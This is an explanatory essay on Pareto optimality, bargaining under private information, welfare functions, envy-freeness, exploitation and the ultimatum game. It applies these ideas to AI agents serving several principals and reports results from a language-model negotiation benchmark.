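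Spurious agreement can be much more destructive than a bet. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* mentions two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident. Suppose they could split a prize worth 10 evenly, or fight for all of it and lose 2 each in the fighting. If each side is 80% sure of winning, each expects 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6 from fighting, which is more than the 5 it would get from splitting. So by their own beliefs, war is a Pareto improvement on peace, even though it reduces their combined total from 10 to 6.

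Gilboa and colleagues propose a stricter test. A change passes if everyone it affects prefers it and there is also a single set of probabilities $p_0$ that would justify it for all of them:

$$\sum_s p_0(s)\,u_i(\text{new}, s) > \sum_s p_0(s)\,u_i(\text{old}, s) \quad \text{for every } i \text{ affected}$$

The oil bet fails because Ann gains on average only if the chance of expensive oil is above 1/2, and Bill gains only if it is below 1/2. The war also fails, because the two sides' expected payoffs add up to 6 under any shared probability, and each side would need more than 5.

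The test still lets people with different beliefs share risks. In another of Gilboa and colleagues' examples, Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She puts the chance of success at 90% but won't risk her own money. Barry puts it at 30% and is willing to invest the million for half the profit. The deal doesn't depend on their disagreement, because Barry comes out ahead on average at any probability above 1/6 and Agnes gains at any probability above zero.

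An agent could run the second half of this test using only the payoffs, without knowing what anyone believes, which is an advantage when people might misreport their beliefs. The shared probabilities may be ones that nobody holds. Gilboa and colleagues defend this on the ground that if each person might be wrong, they might all be. In a later paper, *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson argue that the test may be too narrow for people who don't attach definite probabilities to events. The test also doesn't protect anyone ex post, so Barry will still be worse off if the company fails.

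Mongin extends his objection to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end the traditional way of life and make poor people's lives easier. One group wants only the first effect and the other wants only the second, but each thinks its gain outweighs its loss. Mongin denies that even this agreement settles the matter. This seems too strict for the no-harm rule, because nobody is mistaken about the facts and everyone prefers the outcome to the status quo, as in the swap of fruit.

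### Priorities that follow the better predictor

Disagreement is harder to handle when one agent serves several principals. If they have the same beliefs, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that a Pareto-optimal agent maximises a weighted sum of their payoffs, with fixed weights. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, showed that this result does not hold when their beliefs differ.

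In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a payoff of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an equal split. A robot that maximises a weighted average of their payoffs with fixed weights would not follow this policy. Once it has seen the cake, it gives Alice all of it if her weight is above 2/3, gives Bob all of it if her weight is below 1/3, and splits it if her weight is in between, whatever the colour.

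Critch's theorem states what a Pareto-optimal agent has to do instead. After observations $o$, it chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$w_1\,P_1(o)\,\mathbb{E}_1[u_1 \mid o, a] + w_2\,P_2(o)\,\mathbb{E}_2[u_2 \mid o, a]$$

Here $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the principals' starting weights, $P_i(o)$ is the probability that principal $i$ gave to those observations given the agent's earlier actions, and $\mathbb{E}_i$ is an average under that principal's beliefs. The agent judges each principal's interests by that principal's own beliefs, and shifts its priorities towards whoever predicted the observations better. With equal starting weights, a red cake changes the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's from 1:1 to 9:1, so Alice gets the cake.

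The proof starts from the fact that an agent that can choose between policies at random can achieve any mixture of their expected payoffs. Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises some weighted sum of the payoffs the two principals expect. That sum is also the expected payoff in an imaginary world where a hidden coin decides whose beliefs are true and whose payoff counts. In that world, the agent's observations would gradually reveal how the coin had landed. The changing weight on each principal's payoff is the agent's current probability that the coin chose that principal.

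*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) presents the same theorem and suggests that contracts between people with different beliefs also tend to contain hidden bets. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tries out the theorem in a simulated grid. One principal wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would work. The other wanted goal 2 and believed that a fifth of moves would fail. In a world where moves always worked, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. By then the first principal's relative weight had risen about sixfold, because the second had given eight successes in a row a probability of 0.8⁸, or 0.17. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed, and the weight of the principal who had thought this impossible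 fell permanently to zero.

This seems harsh on a principal who has made one mistake. Desai and colleagues found that the losing principal's expected future reward dropped sharply once the bet was settled, and they worry that such a principal may be tempted to stop cooperating. Critch and Russell note that the arrangement works only if both sides are willing to honour it after they know who has lost.

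The cake agreement also fails the no-betting test. Alice prefers it to an equal split only if the probability of red is above 2/3, and Bob only if it is below 1/3, so no single probability would lead both to prefer it. Whatever the colour, one of them gets nothing, and their payoffs add up to 30 instead of 40 (on a common scale). A household assistant that followed the theorem would gradually give less weight to whichever family member was worse informed, which few families would want.

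The best argument for the theorem is Critch's reason for working on it. He wants rivals such as two states to share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build separate ones, and each will find sharing more attractive if it expects to benefit more from it. If the alternative is an arms race, an agreement that depends on the two sides holding different beliefs could still be worth having. But Critch also says that Pareto optimality isn't enough, and that principals may have reason to misreport their beliefs. On balance, the theorem is at least as strong an argument against ex ante Pareto optimality as a goal for shared agents as it is against fixed weights.

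### Private information

Ann and Bill could be open about their disagreement, but in most bargains people also know things they would rather hide. Suppose an object is worth $c$ to its seller and $v$ to a buyer. Each knows only their own figure and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Whenever $v$ is above $c$, a sale at any price in between is a Pareto improvement. If all such sales took place, the average combined gain would be 1/6, counting cases without a sale as zero.

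However, the buyer can get a lower price by understating $v$, and the seller a higher one by overstating $c$. A broker could prevent either from gaining by lying if it charged the buyer the seller's stated cost and paid the seller the buyer's stated value. But the broker would then have to cover the gap between $v$ and $c$ in every sale, for an expected loss of 1/6, which equals the entire expected gain from trade.

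Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no cleverer scheme can manage with a smaller subsidy. If the possible values and costs overlap, and every figure in each range is possible, no bargaining procedure can meet all of these conditions:

- the sale takes place whenever $v$ is above $c$, and only then
- each side does best by being honest if the other is
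- neither side expects to lose by taking part
- nobody else puts in money

The honesty condition allows for every kind of haggling. If people haggle strategically, we can imagine a machine that asks for their true values and then plays their strategies for them. They would have no reason to lie to it.

The no-loss condition applies when each side knows its own value but not the other's, a stage between ex ante and ex post. Checking for harm earlier makes more improvements possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite mention earlier schemes that achieve every worthwhile trade without a subsidy, but under which some people expect to lose once they know their own value. Two people who signed up to such a scheme before knowing their values could both expect to gain, given a suitable fixed payment between them.

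Without a subsidy, the best procedure for values and costs between 0 and 1 makes a sale only when $v$ exceeds $c$ by at least 1/4. If $x$ is the gap between them, its density is $1-x$ for positive $x$, so the average gain is

$$\int_{1/4}^{1} x(1-x)\,dx = \frac{9}{64} \approx 0.141$$

This is about 84% of the maximum possible gain of 1/6. The procedure misses 7 of every 16 worthwhile sales, but these are the sales with the smallest gains.

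A simple game studied by Chatterjee and Samuelson reaches this limit. Buyer and seller each name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, a buyer who values the item at $v$ offers $\tfrac{2}{3}v + \tfrac{1}{12}$, and a seller with cost $c$ asks for $\tfrac{2}{3}c + \tfrac{1}{4}$. With $v$ at 0.7 and $c$ at 0.5, the buyer offers 0.55 and the seller asks for about 0.58, so they don't trade, even though a sale could have benefited both. Neither has broken the no-harm rule, because a failed deal leaves both as well off as before.

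*Status Quo Bias in Bargaining* (McKelvey and Page, 2000) finds, under similar assumptions, that the most efficient procedure is always biased towards the status quo. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) accordingly describes private information as a fundamental cost of making deals.

But the theorem has limits. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a case where the seller's cost is either 1 or 4, the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 achieves every worthwhile sale. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites results showing that the loss disappears as the number of buyers and sellers grows. Deng and colleagues prove in *Approximately Efficient Bilateral Trade* that some procedure always secures at least a constant fraction of the possible gains.

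### Agents that can check each other's information

AI agents might be able to avoid some of these losses by showing each other their evidence. An example from Mongin shows how much this could help. An urn contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back, without seeing the other's. A mediator asks each whether the number of white balls drawn is likely to be even, counting zero as even. Someone who has drawn a white ball will assume that the other probably drew a black one, and answer no. If both answer no, both must have drawn white, so the number is certainly even and a mediator who accepted their unanimous opinion would be wrong.

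If the two people heard each other's answers, they could work this out. Mongin connects the example to Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that people who start with the same probabilities cannot knowingly go on disagreeing. Agents that exchanged evidence could therefore clear up some disagreements before anyone bet on them. Critch's theorem assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch and Russell call for methods to help the principals share information first.

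Values are harder to share. If buyer and seller could both prove their figures, they could trade at the midpoint whenever $v$ was above $c$ and collect the full 1/6. But if only the buyer's value could be checked, the seller could ask for a price just below it and take nearly all the gain. The buyer gains about 0.07 on average in Chatterjee and Samuelson's game, so the buyer's agent would have good reason to hide the value even though disclosing it would increase the total gain.

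A more basic problem is that inspecting an agent reveals only what its principal told it. A buyer who is willing to pay £700 can tell her agent that her limit is £550, and the agent can then honestly prove that this is the limit it was given. The bargaining has moved from the agents to their principals, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies there instead. Verification can still help when a value depends on facts that leave records, such as what a supplier paid for its stock, but it helps much less when the value depends on how badly somebody wants something.

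## Why a Pareto-optimal outcome can be unfair

Even if two agents reach the Pareto frontier, the outcome may be terrible for one of them. Srinivasa and Deshmukh warn against relying on Pareto optimality alone, and they describe a game in which one point on the frontier gives a player a negative payoff. They point out that if Pareto optimality is the only standard, even an oppressive arrangement can count as fair.

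For example, suppose A and B can reach five outcomes, with A's payoff listed first: P (1, 1), T (4, 3), Q (5, 5), R (8, 4) and S (14, −1). The payoffs are on a common scale where 0 is neither good nor bad. If A and B fail to agree, they get P.

Q, R and S are Pareto-optimal. P and T are not, because both players do better at Q and at R. S is Pareto-optimal only because A would get less in any other outcome, as with a lone defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In general, if an outcome gives one player more than every other outcome does, it is Pareto-optimal no matter what the other players get.

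The no-harm rule does somewhat better. With the status quo as the baseline, an agent at P may move to T, Q or R but not to S, since B would drop from 1 to −1. But if the players are already at S, the rule permits no move, because A would lose at least 6 under every alternative. This is the problem of unjust starting points again. The rule also doesn't determine whether to move from P to Q or to R. A's agent would pick R and B's agent would pick Q. The outcome depends on who moves first, because neither Q nor R is a Pareto improvement on the other.

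### Three welfare functions

To choose among Q, R and S, we need a welfare function, a formula that turns everyone's payoffs into one score. These are three of the best known:

- the sum, $u_A + u_B$
- the Nash product, $(u_A - d_A)(u_B - d_B)$, where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the payoffs at the disagreement point
- the lowest payoff, $\min(u_A, u_B)$

| Outcome | Payoffs | Sum | Nash product over P | Lowest payoff |
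|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| T | 4, 3 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Q | 5, 5 | 10 | 16 | **5** |
| R | 8, 4 | 12 | **21** | 4 |
| S | 14, −1 | **13** | – | −1 |

The sum of the payoffs is highest at S, the Nash product is highest at R, and the smaller of the two payoffs is highest at Q. S has no Nash product because B would do better by refusing to agree. All three functions rank P below T, and T below Q and R. Any function that rises whenever both players' payoffs rise must do the same. The three rankings differ only where one player gains and the other loses, and Pareto comparisons can't rank those outcomes.

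As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, rescaling one player's payoffs can change which outcome has the highest total. If we double B's payoffs, R has the highest sum (16, against 15 for Q and 12 for S). R now also has the highest minimum payoff, since both players get 8. Only the ranking by Nash product stays the same, because doubling one player's gains doubles every product.

The Nash product depends on the disagreement point. Suppose B could get 3 without A's help. The gains at Q are then 4 and 2, with a product of 8, and the gains at R are 7 and 1, with a product of 7, so the formula selects Q. A player who has a better alternative to a deal does better under this formula. That makes the formula a plausible account of how two shrewd people would bargain, but it's less clear that the resulting bargain is fair.

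*Welfarist Control Design* includes a theorem that a continuous function of the individual payoffs can represent any ranking of three or more outcomes that meets three conditions. The ranking must put an outcome first when everyone prefers it, must not jump when payoffs change slightly, and must compare any two outcomes using only the payoffs at those two. The Nash product breaks the last condition, since changing B's payoff at P reversed the order of Q and R. Under rules that break it, according to the paper, someone can manipulate the result by altering an option that nobody is going to choose. In the paper's example, a rule divides each agent's cost by the range of costs that agent might face. Outcomes with costs of (2, 4) and (4, 2) tie when the third option is (3, 3), but the first one wins when the third option is (1, 8).

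The theorem does not specify which function to use, and the choice can matter a good deal in practice. The same paper describes an electricity grid that cannot take all the solar power its users produce, so the operator has to decide whose supply to cut. The paper discusses three rules from the engineering literature: minimise the total cut, minimise the largest cut, or maximise the sum of the logarithms of what each user still supplies. The third rule is equivalent to maximising the Nash product with zero supply as the disagreement point.

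In a simplified case, one household can supply 2 kilowatts, another can supply 10, and the grid can take 8. Under the first rule, any division of the 8 kilowatts is acceptable. Minimising the largest cut reduces each household's supply by 2 kilowatts, so the small household supplies nothing. The logarithmic rule lets the small household supply its full 2 kilowatts and the large one 6. The rule that sounds most egalitarian is the harshest on the small household because it equalises the cuts rather than what each household has left.

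### Envy

A division of goods is envy-free if nobody would rather have somebody else's share than their own. This standard of fairness doesn't require us to compare Alice's satisfaction with Bob's on a common scale, because each person judges all the shares by their own preferences.

Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing four apples and four bananas. An apple is worth 2 to Alice and 1 to Bob, and a banana is worth 1 to Alice and 2 to Bob. If each gets two of each fruit, neither envies the other, but the division isn't Pareto-optimal. Each gets fruit worth 6 to them, and each would get 8 if Alice had all the apples and Bob all the bananas. That division is Pareto-optimal, and neither envies the other. If Bob gets everything, the division is also Pareto-optimal, but Alice envies him. Giving Alice three apples and Bob the rest is Pareto-optimal and causes no envy, although she then gets 6 and he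 gets 9.

Hal Varian showed in 1974 that a division with both properties exists under fairly mild conditions: people can split the goods as finely as they like, everyone always wants more, and a mixture of two equally good bundles is at least as good as either. In his proof, everyone gets the same budget and buys what they want at market prices. Nobody envies anyone else, because each person could have bought any other person's bundle, and competitive trade leaves no Pareto improvement available. When payoffs add up across goods, as they do with the fruit, a division that maximises the product of the payoffs also has both properties.

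Pareto optimality and freedom from envy can conflict when parts of different goods are less useful in combination. Suppose two firms share a pair of identical computers, one free for four hours and the other for two, and each firm's job has to stay on one machine. If they split the first computer's time equally, each gets two useful hours, and no envy-free division can give them more. But if one firm takes the first computer for four hours and the other takes the second for two, the first firm gains two hours and the second is no worse off, though it now envies the first. Indivisible goods cause the same conflict. If two people want the same house, giving it to either leaves the other envious, while giving it to neither avoids envy but wastes the house.

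Envy-freeness is also no help with the five outcomes above, because we know only the players' payoffs and not what shares produced them.

### When equality makes everyone worse off

Knocking down the house is the opposite failure, a fair outcome that nobody should want. In the earlier example, the Gini index likewise ranked costs of 3 for each of two agents above costs of 1 and 2, even though the equal costs leave both agents worse off. According to *Welfarist Control Design*, other common measures of inequality (the Jain index, the Hoover index and the coefficient of variation) rank the two outcomes the same way.

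For two people with positive payoffs, the Gini index is

$$G = \frac{|u_A - u_B|}{2\,(u_A + u_B)}$$

It is 0 at both P and Q, 1/14 at T and 1/6 at R. An agent that minimised it would therefore be indifferent between giving both players 1 and giving both 5. If R were the only alternative to P, the agent would leave both players with 1 rather than give them 8 and 4.

People who care about equality don't have to accept this. Ranking outcomes by their lowest payoff is strongly egalitarian, but never places an outcome above one that is better for everybody. The mistake is to use a measure meant only to describe inequality as the whole objective. Efficiency and equality also don't always conflict. *Welfarist Control Design* divides a budget among three agents who benefit from it to different degrees, and finds that some allocations that leave part of the budget unspent are both more equal and better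 in total than others that spend it all.

### Optimality beside destitution

In *Pareto's Revenge*, Kanbur (2005) recalls liking a remark that the economist Amartya Sen made in a seminar: "A society can be Pareto Optimal and still be perfectly disgusting." If some people in a society are rich, others are starving, and the only way to feed the starving is to take something from the rich, then no change is a Pareto improvement and the society is Pareto-optimal. But it's not a good society, so Pareto optimality can't be enough to make a society good.

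An agent that searches for Pareto improvements and stops when it runs out of them treats any Pareto-optimal outcome as good enough. A defender of the criterion can accept that such an outcome can be unfair and reply that optimality was only ever a necessary condition. That reply is fair from an economist who goes on to ask about distribution, but it doesn't help the agent's designer, because the agent stops before considering distribution.

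As a student, Kanbur was outraged that taking a dollar from a billionaire and giving it to a pauper did not count as a Pareto improvement. Economists have since adopted explicit welfare functions. If we add up the logarithms of people's incomes, for instance, an extra dollar for someone with an income of $1,000 counts about a thousand times as much as one for someone with an income of $1 million.

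Kanbur later returned partway to the Pareto standard. He is willing to weigh a rich person's loss against a poor person's gain, but he doesn't want one poor person's gain to cancel out another's loss. In his example, a reform makes one poor person better off by 100 and another, equally poor, worse off by 30, which reduces total poverty by 70. At a cost of 10, the government could redesign the reform so that each gains 30, which reduces total poverty by only 60. Kanbur prefers the second version. Putting more weight on the poorest doesn't satisfy him, because he could construct a similar example for any set of weights.

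He also has a practical reason. People who would lose from a reform resist it, probably harder than the winners push for it, and the fight uses up resources. A reform that benefits all the poor may therefore be the only one that can go through.

Kanbur admits that his view risks paralysis, because nearly every policy hurts some poor person. He answers that the view is a value judgement, which practical difficulties can't refute. His position still suggests a useful amendment to the no-harm rule, applying it strictly to people below some minimum and allowing losses to those well above it. With the minimum at 0, an agent could then move from S to R, because A would still have 8 and B would rise from −1 to 4. But somebody has to set the minimum and put different people's payoffs on a common scale.

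### The Paretian liberal

Sen's destitution argument shows that Pareto optimality isn't enough. His 1970 theorem also challenges the milder idea that we should at least follow unanimous preferences.

Sen (1970) starts from the idea that some choices should be left to the individual. Whether you sleep on your back or your belly is up to you, even if most of your neighbours have a preference about it. In his best-known example, either a prudish man reads a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a lewd man reads it, or nobody does.

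- The prude would most like nobody to read it. Failing that, he would rather read it himself than let the lewd enjoy it.
- The lewd would most like the prude to read it, for the good of his education. Failing that, he would rather read it himself than see it wasted.

If each man decides about his own reading, society should rank "nobody" above "the prude", since the prude doesn't want to read the book, and "the lewd" above "nobody", since the lewd does. So "the lewd" ranks above "the prude". But both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd, so the Pareto criterion ranks "the prude" above "the lewd", which makes the ranking circular.

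Sen proved that this problem is general. No rule for ranking social outcomes can handle every possible set of preferences, respect unanimous preferences, and give at least two people the final say over one choice each. The proof works even if those two people have very little liberty. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (2009), a set of lecture slides that shares its title with Sen's paper, each of them can insist on one option over another but not the reverse. Suppose the first person can insist on *x* over *y*, and the second on *z* over *w*. Suppose also that the first person ranks the options *w*, *x*, *y*, *z* from best to worst, and the second ranks them *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*. Both prefer *w* to *x* and *y* to *z*, so the social ranking has to go in a circle, with *x* above *y*, *y* above *z*, *z* above *w* and *w* above *x*.

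One response is that the two men can make a deal in which the prude reads the book and the lewd doesn't, an outcome they both prefer. If liberty includes the freedom to sign away one's rights, this seems to remove the conflict. But once the deal is made, the prude has good reason to skip the pages, and enforcing the contract would mean checking what each man reads in private, which is itself illiberal. A person can also prefer an outcome and still think it wrong to bargain for it.

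Another response is to apply the Pareto criterion only to the choice of a system of rights, and then leave people alone within it. Or we could ignore preferences about other people's private lives. That removes the circle here, but the criterion then no longer applies to everything people care about. Sen suggested that liberty may depend less on the rule for social choice than on people learning to respect one another's choices.

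The theorem matters to an assistant that serves several people. If it knows everything the members of a family want, for themselves and for each other, it may discover that they would all be happier if the father chose what his teenage daughter reads and she chose what he eats. An instruction to pursue Pareto improvements would give the assistant a reason to arrange this, even though most families would rather it didn't interfere.

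Sen concluded that the Pareto criterion can't be a universal rule. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, two law and economics scholars, use a related result to argue that any principle of fairness that gives weight to something besides people's well-being will sometimes recommend making everybody worse off. They take this as a reason to distrust such principles rather than the Pareto criterion. One can't choose between the two conclusions by logic alone, because the choice depends on whether one is more confident about the particular right or about unanimity.

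### Harsh bargains that benefit both sides

In the prude's case, the unanimous preference was about someone else's private life. Unfair bargains are harder for a critic of Pareto to object to, because each side wants the deal for its own benefit.

Suppose a car has broken down on a remote road at night. The driver would pay up to £1,000 for a tow. Only one truck is nearby, and the job would cost its operator £60. In town, where several firms compete, a tow costs £100. The operator asks for £900, and the driver pays. The driver is £100 better off than if he had stayed stranded, and the operator is £840 better off. The no-harm rule permits this, and would permit a price of £999. Any price from £60 to £1,000 is also Pareto-optimal, because changing the price only moves money between them.

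Many people would say that the operator has exploited the driver. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes harmful exploitation, which leaves the victim worse off, from the mutually beneficial kind. It isn't obvious how the second kind can be wrong at all, as the following argument shows:

1. The operator would do nothing wrong by driving past.
2. Both of them are better off with a tow at £900 than if the operator drives past, and the driver consents.
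3. If an action is better for everyone involved than a permissible alternative, and they all consent to it, the action is permissible too.
4. So it's permissible to charge £900.

Premise 1 is false if the driver's life is in danger, since the operator may then have a duty to help. But it seems true for an ordinary breakdown, so a critic needs to reject premise 3.

A rescue case suggests how. Someone may be free to stay out of a burning building because of the risk. But if she goes in and can carry out two children as easily as one, it would be wrong to leave the second behind, even though saving one is better for everyone than saving none. What she should do depends on all her options, not only on whether she improves on the worst permissible one. Similarly, the operator could have charged £100, which would still have left him £40 better off.

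The critic can therefore condemn the price without wishing that the tow had never happened. For the same reason, a ban on harsh prices needn't leave drivers stranded, as long as the fair price still covers the operator's costs. A defender of the £900 price can reply that high prices attract more tow trucks to remote roads at night, which helps future drivers. That may be true, but this defence relies on the total effects of a pricing policy rather than on this driver's gain.

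The critic also has to say what price would be fair. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer proposed comparing the deal with the one the parties would have reached in a competitive market. Kuyumcuoğlu explains in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge* that this test depends only on how the two sides share the gains from the deal, not on how rich or poor they are otherwise. Here the competitive price is about £100, so by this test £900 is unfair.

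Ruth Sample finds Wertheimer's test too conservative. If thousands of desperate people compete for a few jobs, the wage in a competitive market may be next to nothing, and it would pass the test even though many people think such a wage exploitative. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* notes that exploitation can also be structural, with the rules of a whole system unfairly favouring one group. An agent that checks one deal at a time would miss this, even with a good test for each deal.

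A sales agent could at least apply Wertheimer's test, since it can often look up what other customers pay. Without some such limit, an agent good at guessing how desperate people are could charge each of them nearly the most they would pay, and every sale would still be a Pareto improvement.

### The ultimatum game

People don't always accept such offers. The economists Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze introduced the standard experiment in 1982. One player, the allocator, proposes how to split a sum of money. If the other, the recipient, accepts, they split it that way. Otherwise, both get nothing.

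In the ultimatum game, both players get nothing if the recipient refuses the allocator's offer, so any positive offer is a Pareto improvement on refusal, at least in money. A recipient who only wanted money would accept a penny, so an allocator who expected this would offer a penny. But *Modelling the Dynamics of Identity and Fairness in Ultimatum Game* (Chhabra, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier experiments in which the most common offer was about half, and recipients turned down offers of 20% or less about half the time. This suggests that people don't regard a Pareto improvement as reason enough to accept a deal, and will give up money to avoid an unfair one.

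There is a catch in this argument, however. Payoffs are supposed to represent what people prefer, and someone who turns down 10% of the money evidently prefers nothing to 10% on those terms. In a well-known model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, people dislike inequality, especially when they are on the losing side of it. A recipient who gets a share $s$ below one half has a payoff of

$$s - \alpha\,(1 - 2s)$$

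where $\alpha$ measures how much she minds being behind. With $\alpha = 1/3$, she refuses anything below 20%. An offer of 10% gives her a payoff of about −0.17, while refusal gives her 0. In terms of her payoffs, accepting would not be a Pareto improvement at all.

So the experiments don't refute the Pareto criterion applied to preferences, but they show that an agent which applies it to money will misjudge what people will accept and will sometimes leave them feeling worse off. Recipients may also have a strategic reason to refuse low offers, because people known for refusing them will get better ones.

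The no-harm rule lets the recipient's agent refuse an offer if harm is measured against the status quo, because refusing leaves the allocator no worse off than before the game. If harm is instead measured against what the allocator would get if the agent accepted, the agent has to take whatever it is offered, and is as easy to exploit as an agent that may never defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Agents that care about each other might share without a rule about fairness. Chhabra and colleagues tested this with the elastic sense of self, in which an agent counts the other's payoff as partly its own. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Srinivasa and Deshmukh calculate that, if the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, such an agent does better by cooperating once it gives the other's payoff more than a third of the weight it gives its own.

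In the ultimatum game it fails. If an agent keeps a share $x$ of a pot worth 1 and gives the other's share a relative weight $w$, its utility is

$$\frac{x + w(1 - x)}{1 + w}$$

This rises with $x$ whenever $w$ is below 1, so the allocator keeps everything unless it cares about the recipient as much as about itself, in which case it is indifferent between all splits. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma increases the total, whereas here the allocator loses a pound for every pound it gives away. Caring also makes recipients easier to exploit, because they take some satisfaction in the allocator's gain and so accept every split, even one that leaves them nothing.

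Chhabra and colleagues give each agent a fairness threshold and assume that it perceives any share below that threshold as a loss. Losses count for more than gains of the same size, and the agent also applies its own threshold to the other's share. With a threshold of one half, recipients reject any offer below half, however strongly they identify with the agent making it. With a threshold of 0.7, most deals fail, even between agents that identify strongly with each other. Chhabra and colleagues find this odd, because it is like sharing food with a relative while insisting on at least 70% of it. In a second version of the model, an agent's threshold falls as it identifies more with the other, and agents that identify strongly with each other accept almost any split.

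Chhabra and colleagues did not fit these simulations to data on people. The refusals happen because the model includes a threshold, so they don't explain where a sense of fairness comes from. The first model's failure is more informative because it follows from the arithmetic. Agents can weigh each other's interests quite heavily and still divide a fixed sum very unequally.

### How often language models reach the frontier, and how often fairly

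A deal in the ultimatum game has only one number, but real contracts have several terms, so negotiators can fail to reach the Pareto frontier as well as divide the gains unfairly. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, measured both with AgenticPay, a set of 160 simulated negotiations between language models. The tasks cover online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rentals, in eight types of market that range from one buyer and one seller to several buyers and sellers with several products.

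The agents see pictures and descriptions of the product, then exchange messages for up to 20 rounds. Each message includes a complete contract with a price and other terms, such as delivery time or the length of a lease. Each agent has a secret price limit and secret values for the other terms. They reach a deal when both propose the same contract, and the deal is valid only if neither side would have been better off without it.

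A higher price helps the seller exactly as much as it hurts the buyer, so only the other terms of the deal can change their total gain. If faster delivery is worth $10 to the buyer and costs the seller $4, including it adds $6 to the total, whatever the price. Liu and colleagues calculate the largest total gain possible in each task and express the buyer's and seller's gains as fractions of it, $r_b$ and $r_s$. A valid deal between one buyer and one seller is Pareto-optimal when $r_b + r_s = 1$.

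They count a deal as near the frontier if it comes within 0.05 of that line, and as fair too if $r_b r_s$ is at least 0.20. On the frontier itself, this allows splits as uneven as 72 to 28, so it isn't a demanding test. (The paper uses the letter *Q* both for this product and, in its scoring formula, for four times the product. On the second reading, a split of 94 to 6 would pass.)

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 came near the frontier most often, in 21.2% of its deals, but only 8.5% of its deals were both near the frontier and fair. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 came near the frontier in 14.5% of its deals and met both standards in 8.1%. So more than half of Claude's near-optimal deals were unfair, compared with a little under half of GPT-5.4's. No model met both standards in more than 8.9% of its deals. With 160 tasks, the gap between 8.5% and 8.1% is about one deal, while the gap between 21.2% and 14.5%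 is about ten.

Liu and colleagues also scored the results with the three welfare functions from earlier in this section, counting a failed or invalid deal as zero:

| Model | Sum (maximum 1) | Nash product (maximum 0.25) | Lower of the two gains (maximum 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.54 | 0.075 | 0.148 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.43 | 0.064 | 0.126 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.060 | 0.119 |
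| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 0.35 | 0.043 | 0.083 |
| InternVL3-38B | 0.29 | 0.044 | 0.085 |

The top three models rank in the same order under every welfare function here. Only the order of the last two changes, and they nearly tie on two of the measures. The choice of welfare function matters most on the Pareto frontier, but these agents were mostly far below it, where a better contract could have helped both sides. On average, their deals captured between 57% and 67% of the possible gain, depending on the model.

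Agents nearly always agreed on something. Google's Gemini ran out of time in only 0.6% of its negotiations. Yet its gain averaged 0.67 across the deals it agreed to but 0.54 across all tasks. Most of that gap presumably comes from contracts that left one side worse off than no deal, and so weren't Pareto improvements.

Some of the shortfall may be unavoidable. Liu and colleagues measure the agents against a frontier that assumes both sides' private information is known, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem shows that bargainers with private information can't always reach such a frontier. But Myerson and Satterthwaite's best procedure for a simple sale achieved 84% of the possible gain, so private information probably doesn't explain all of the shortfall, even though the two settings differ in many ways. Liu and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the models' failure to work out what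 the other side wants and to trade one term for another.

The lopsided deals are harder to interpret, because neither side had to aim for an equal split. Buyers were instructed to look for a good deal, and sellers to maximise profit "while being reasonable". An agent that bargained hard for its principal and got 80% of the gain was following its instructions, and its deal would also have passed the no-harm rule.

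## Improvements that agents must make together

The no-harm rule permits a negotiator to leave a third of the possible gain unclaimed, because doing so harms no one. It also permits mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because neither player alone can raise the payoffs from 1 each to 6 each. Agents that learn by trial and error usually end up in mutual defection too, because each finds that defecting gives it a higher payoff.

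To get from 1 to 6, both agents have to change at once. They may fail to do so because each expects the other to cheat, or because there are several possible improvements and they can't agree on which one to make. Cheating is the easier problem to solve, at least for agents that can bind themselves.

### Cooperation on condition

Suppose each player submits a computer program to make its decision, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) cites a program from a 1984 paper by Preston McAfee that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, both get 6. If one player submits a different program, McAfee's program defects and that player gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium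 of the larger game in which the players choose programs. A contract that takes effect only once everybody has signed would have the same effect.

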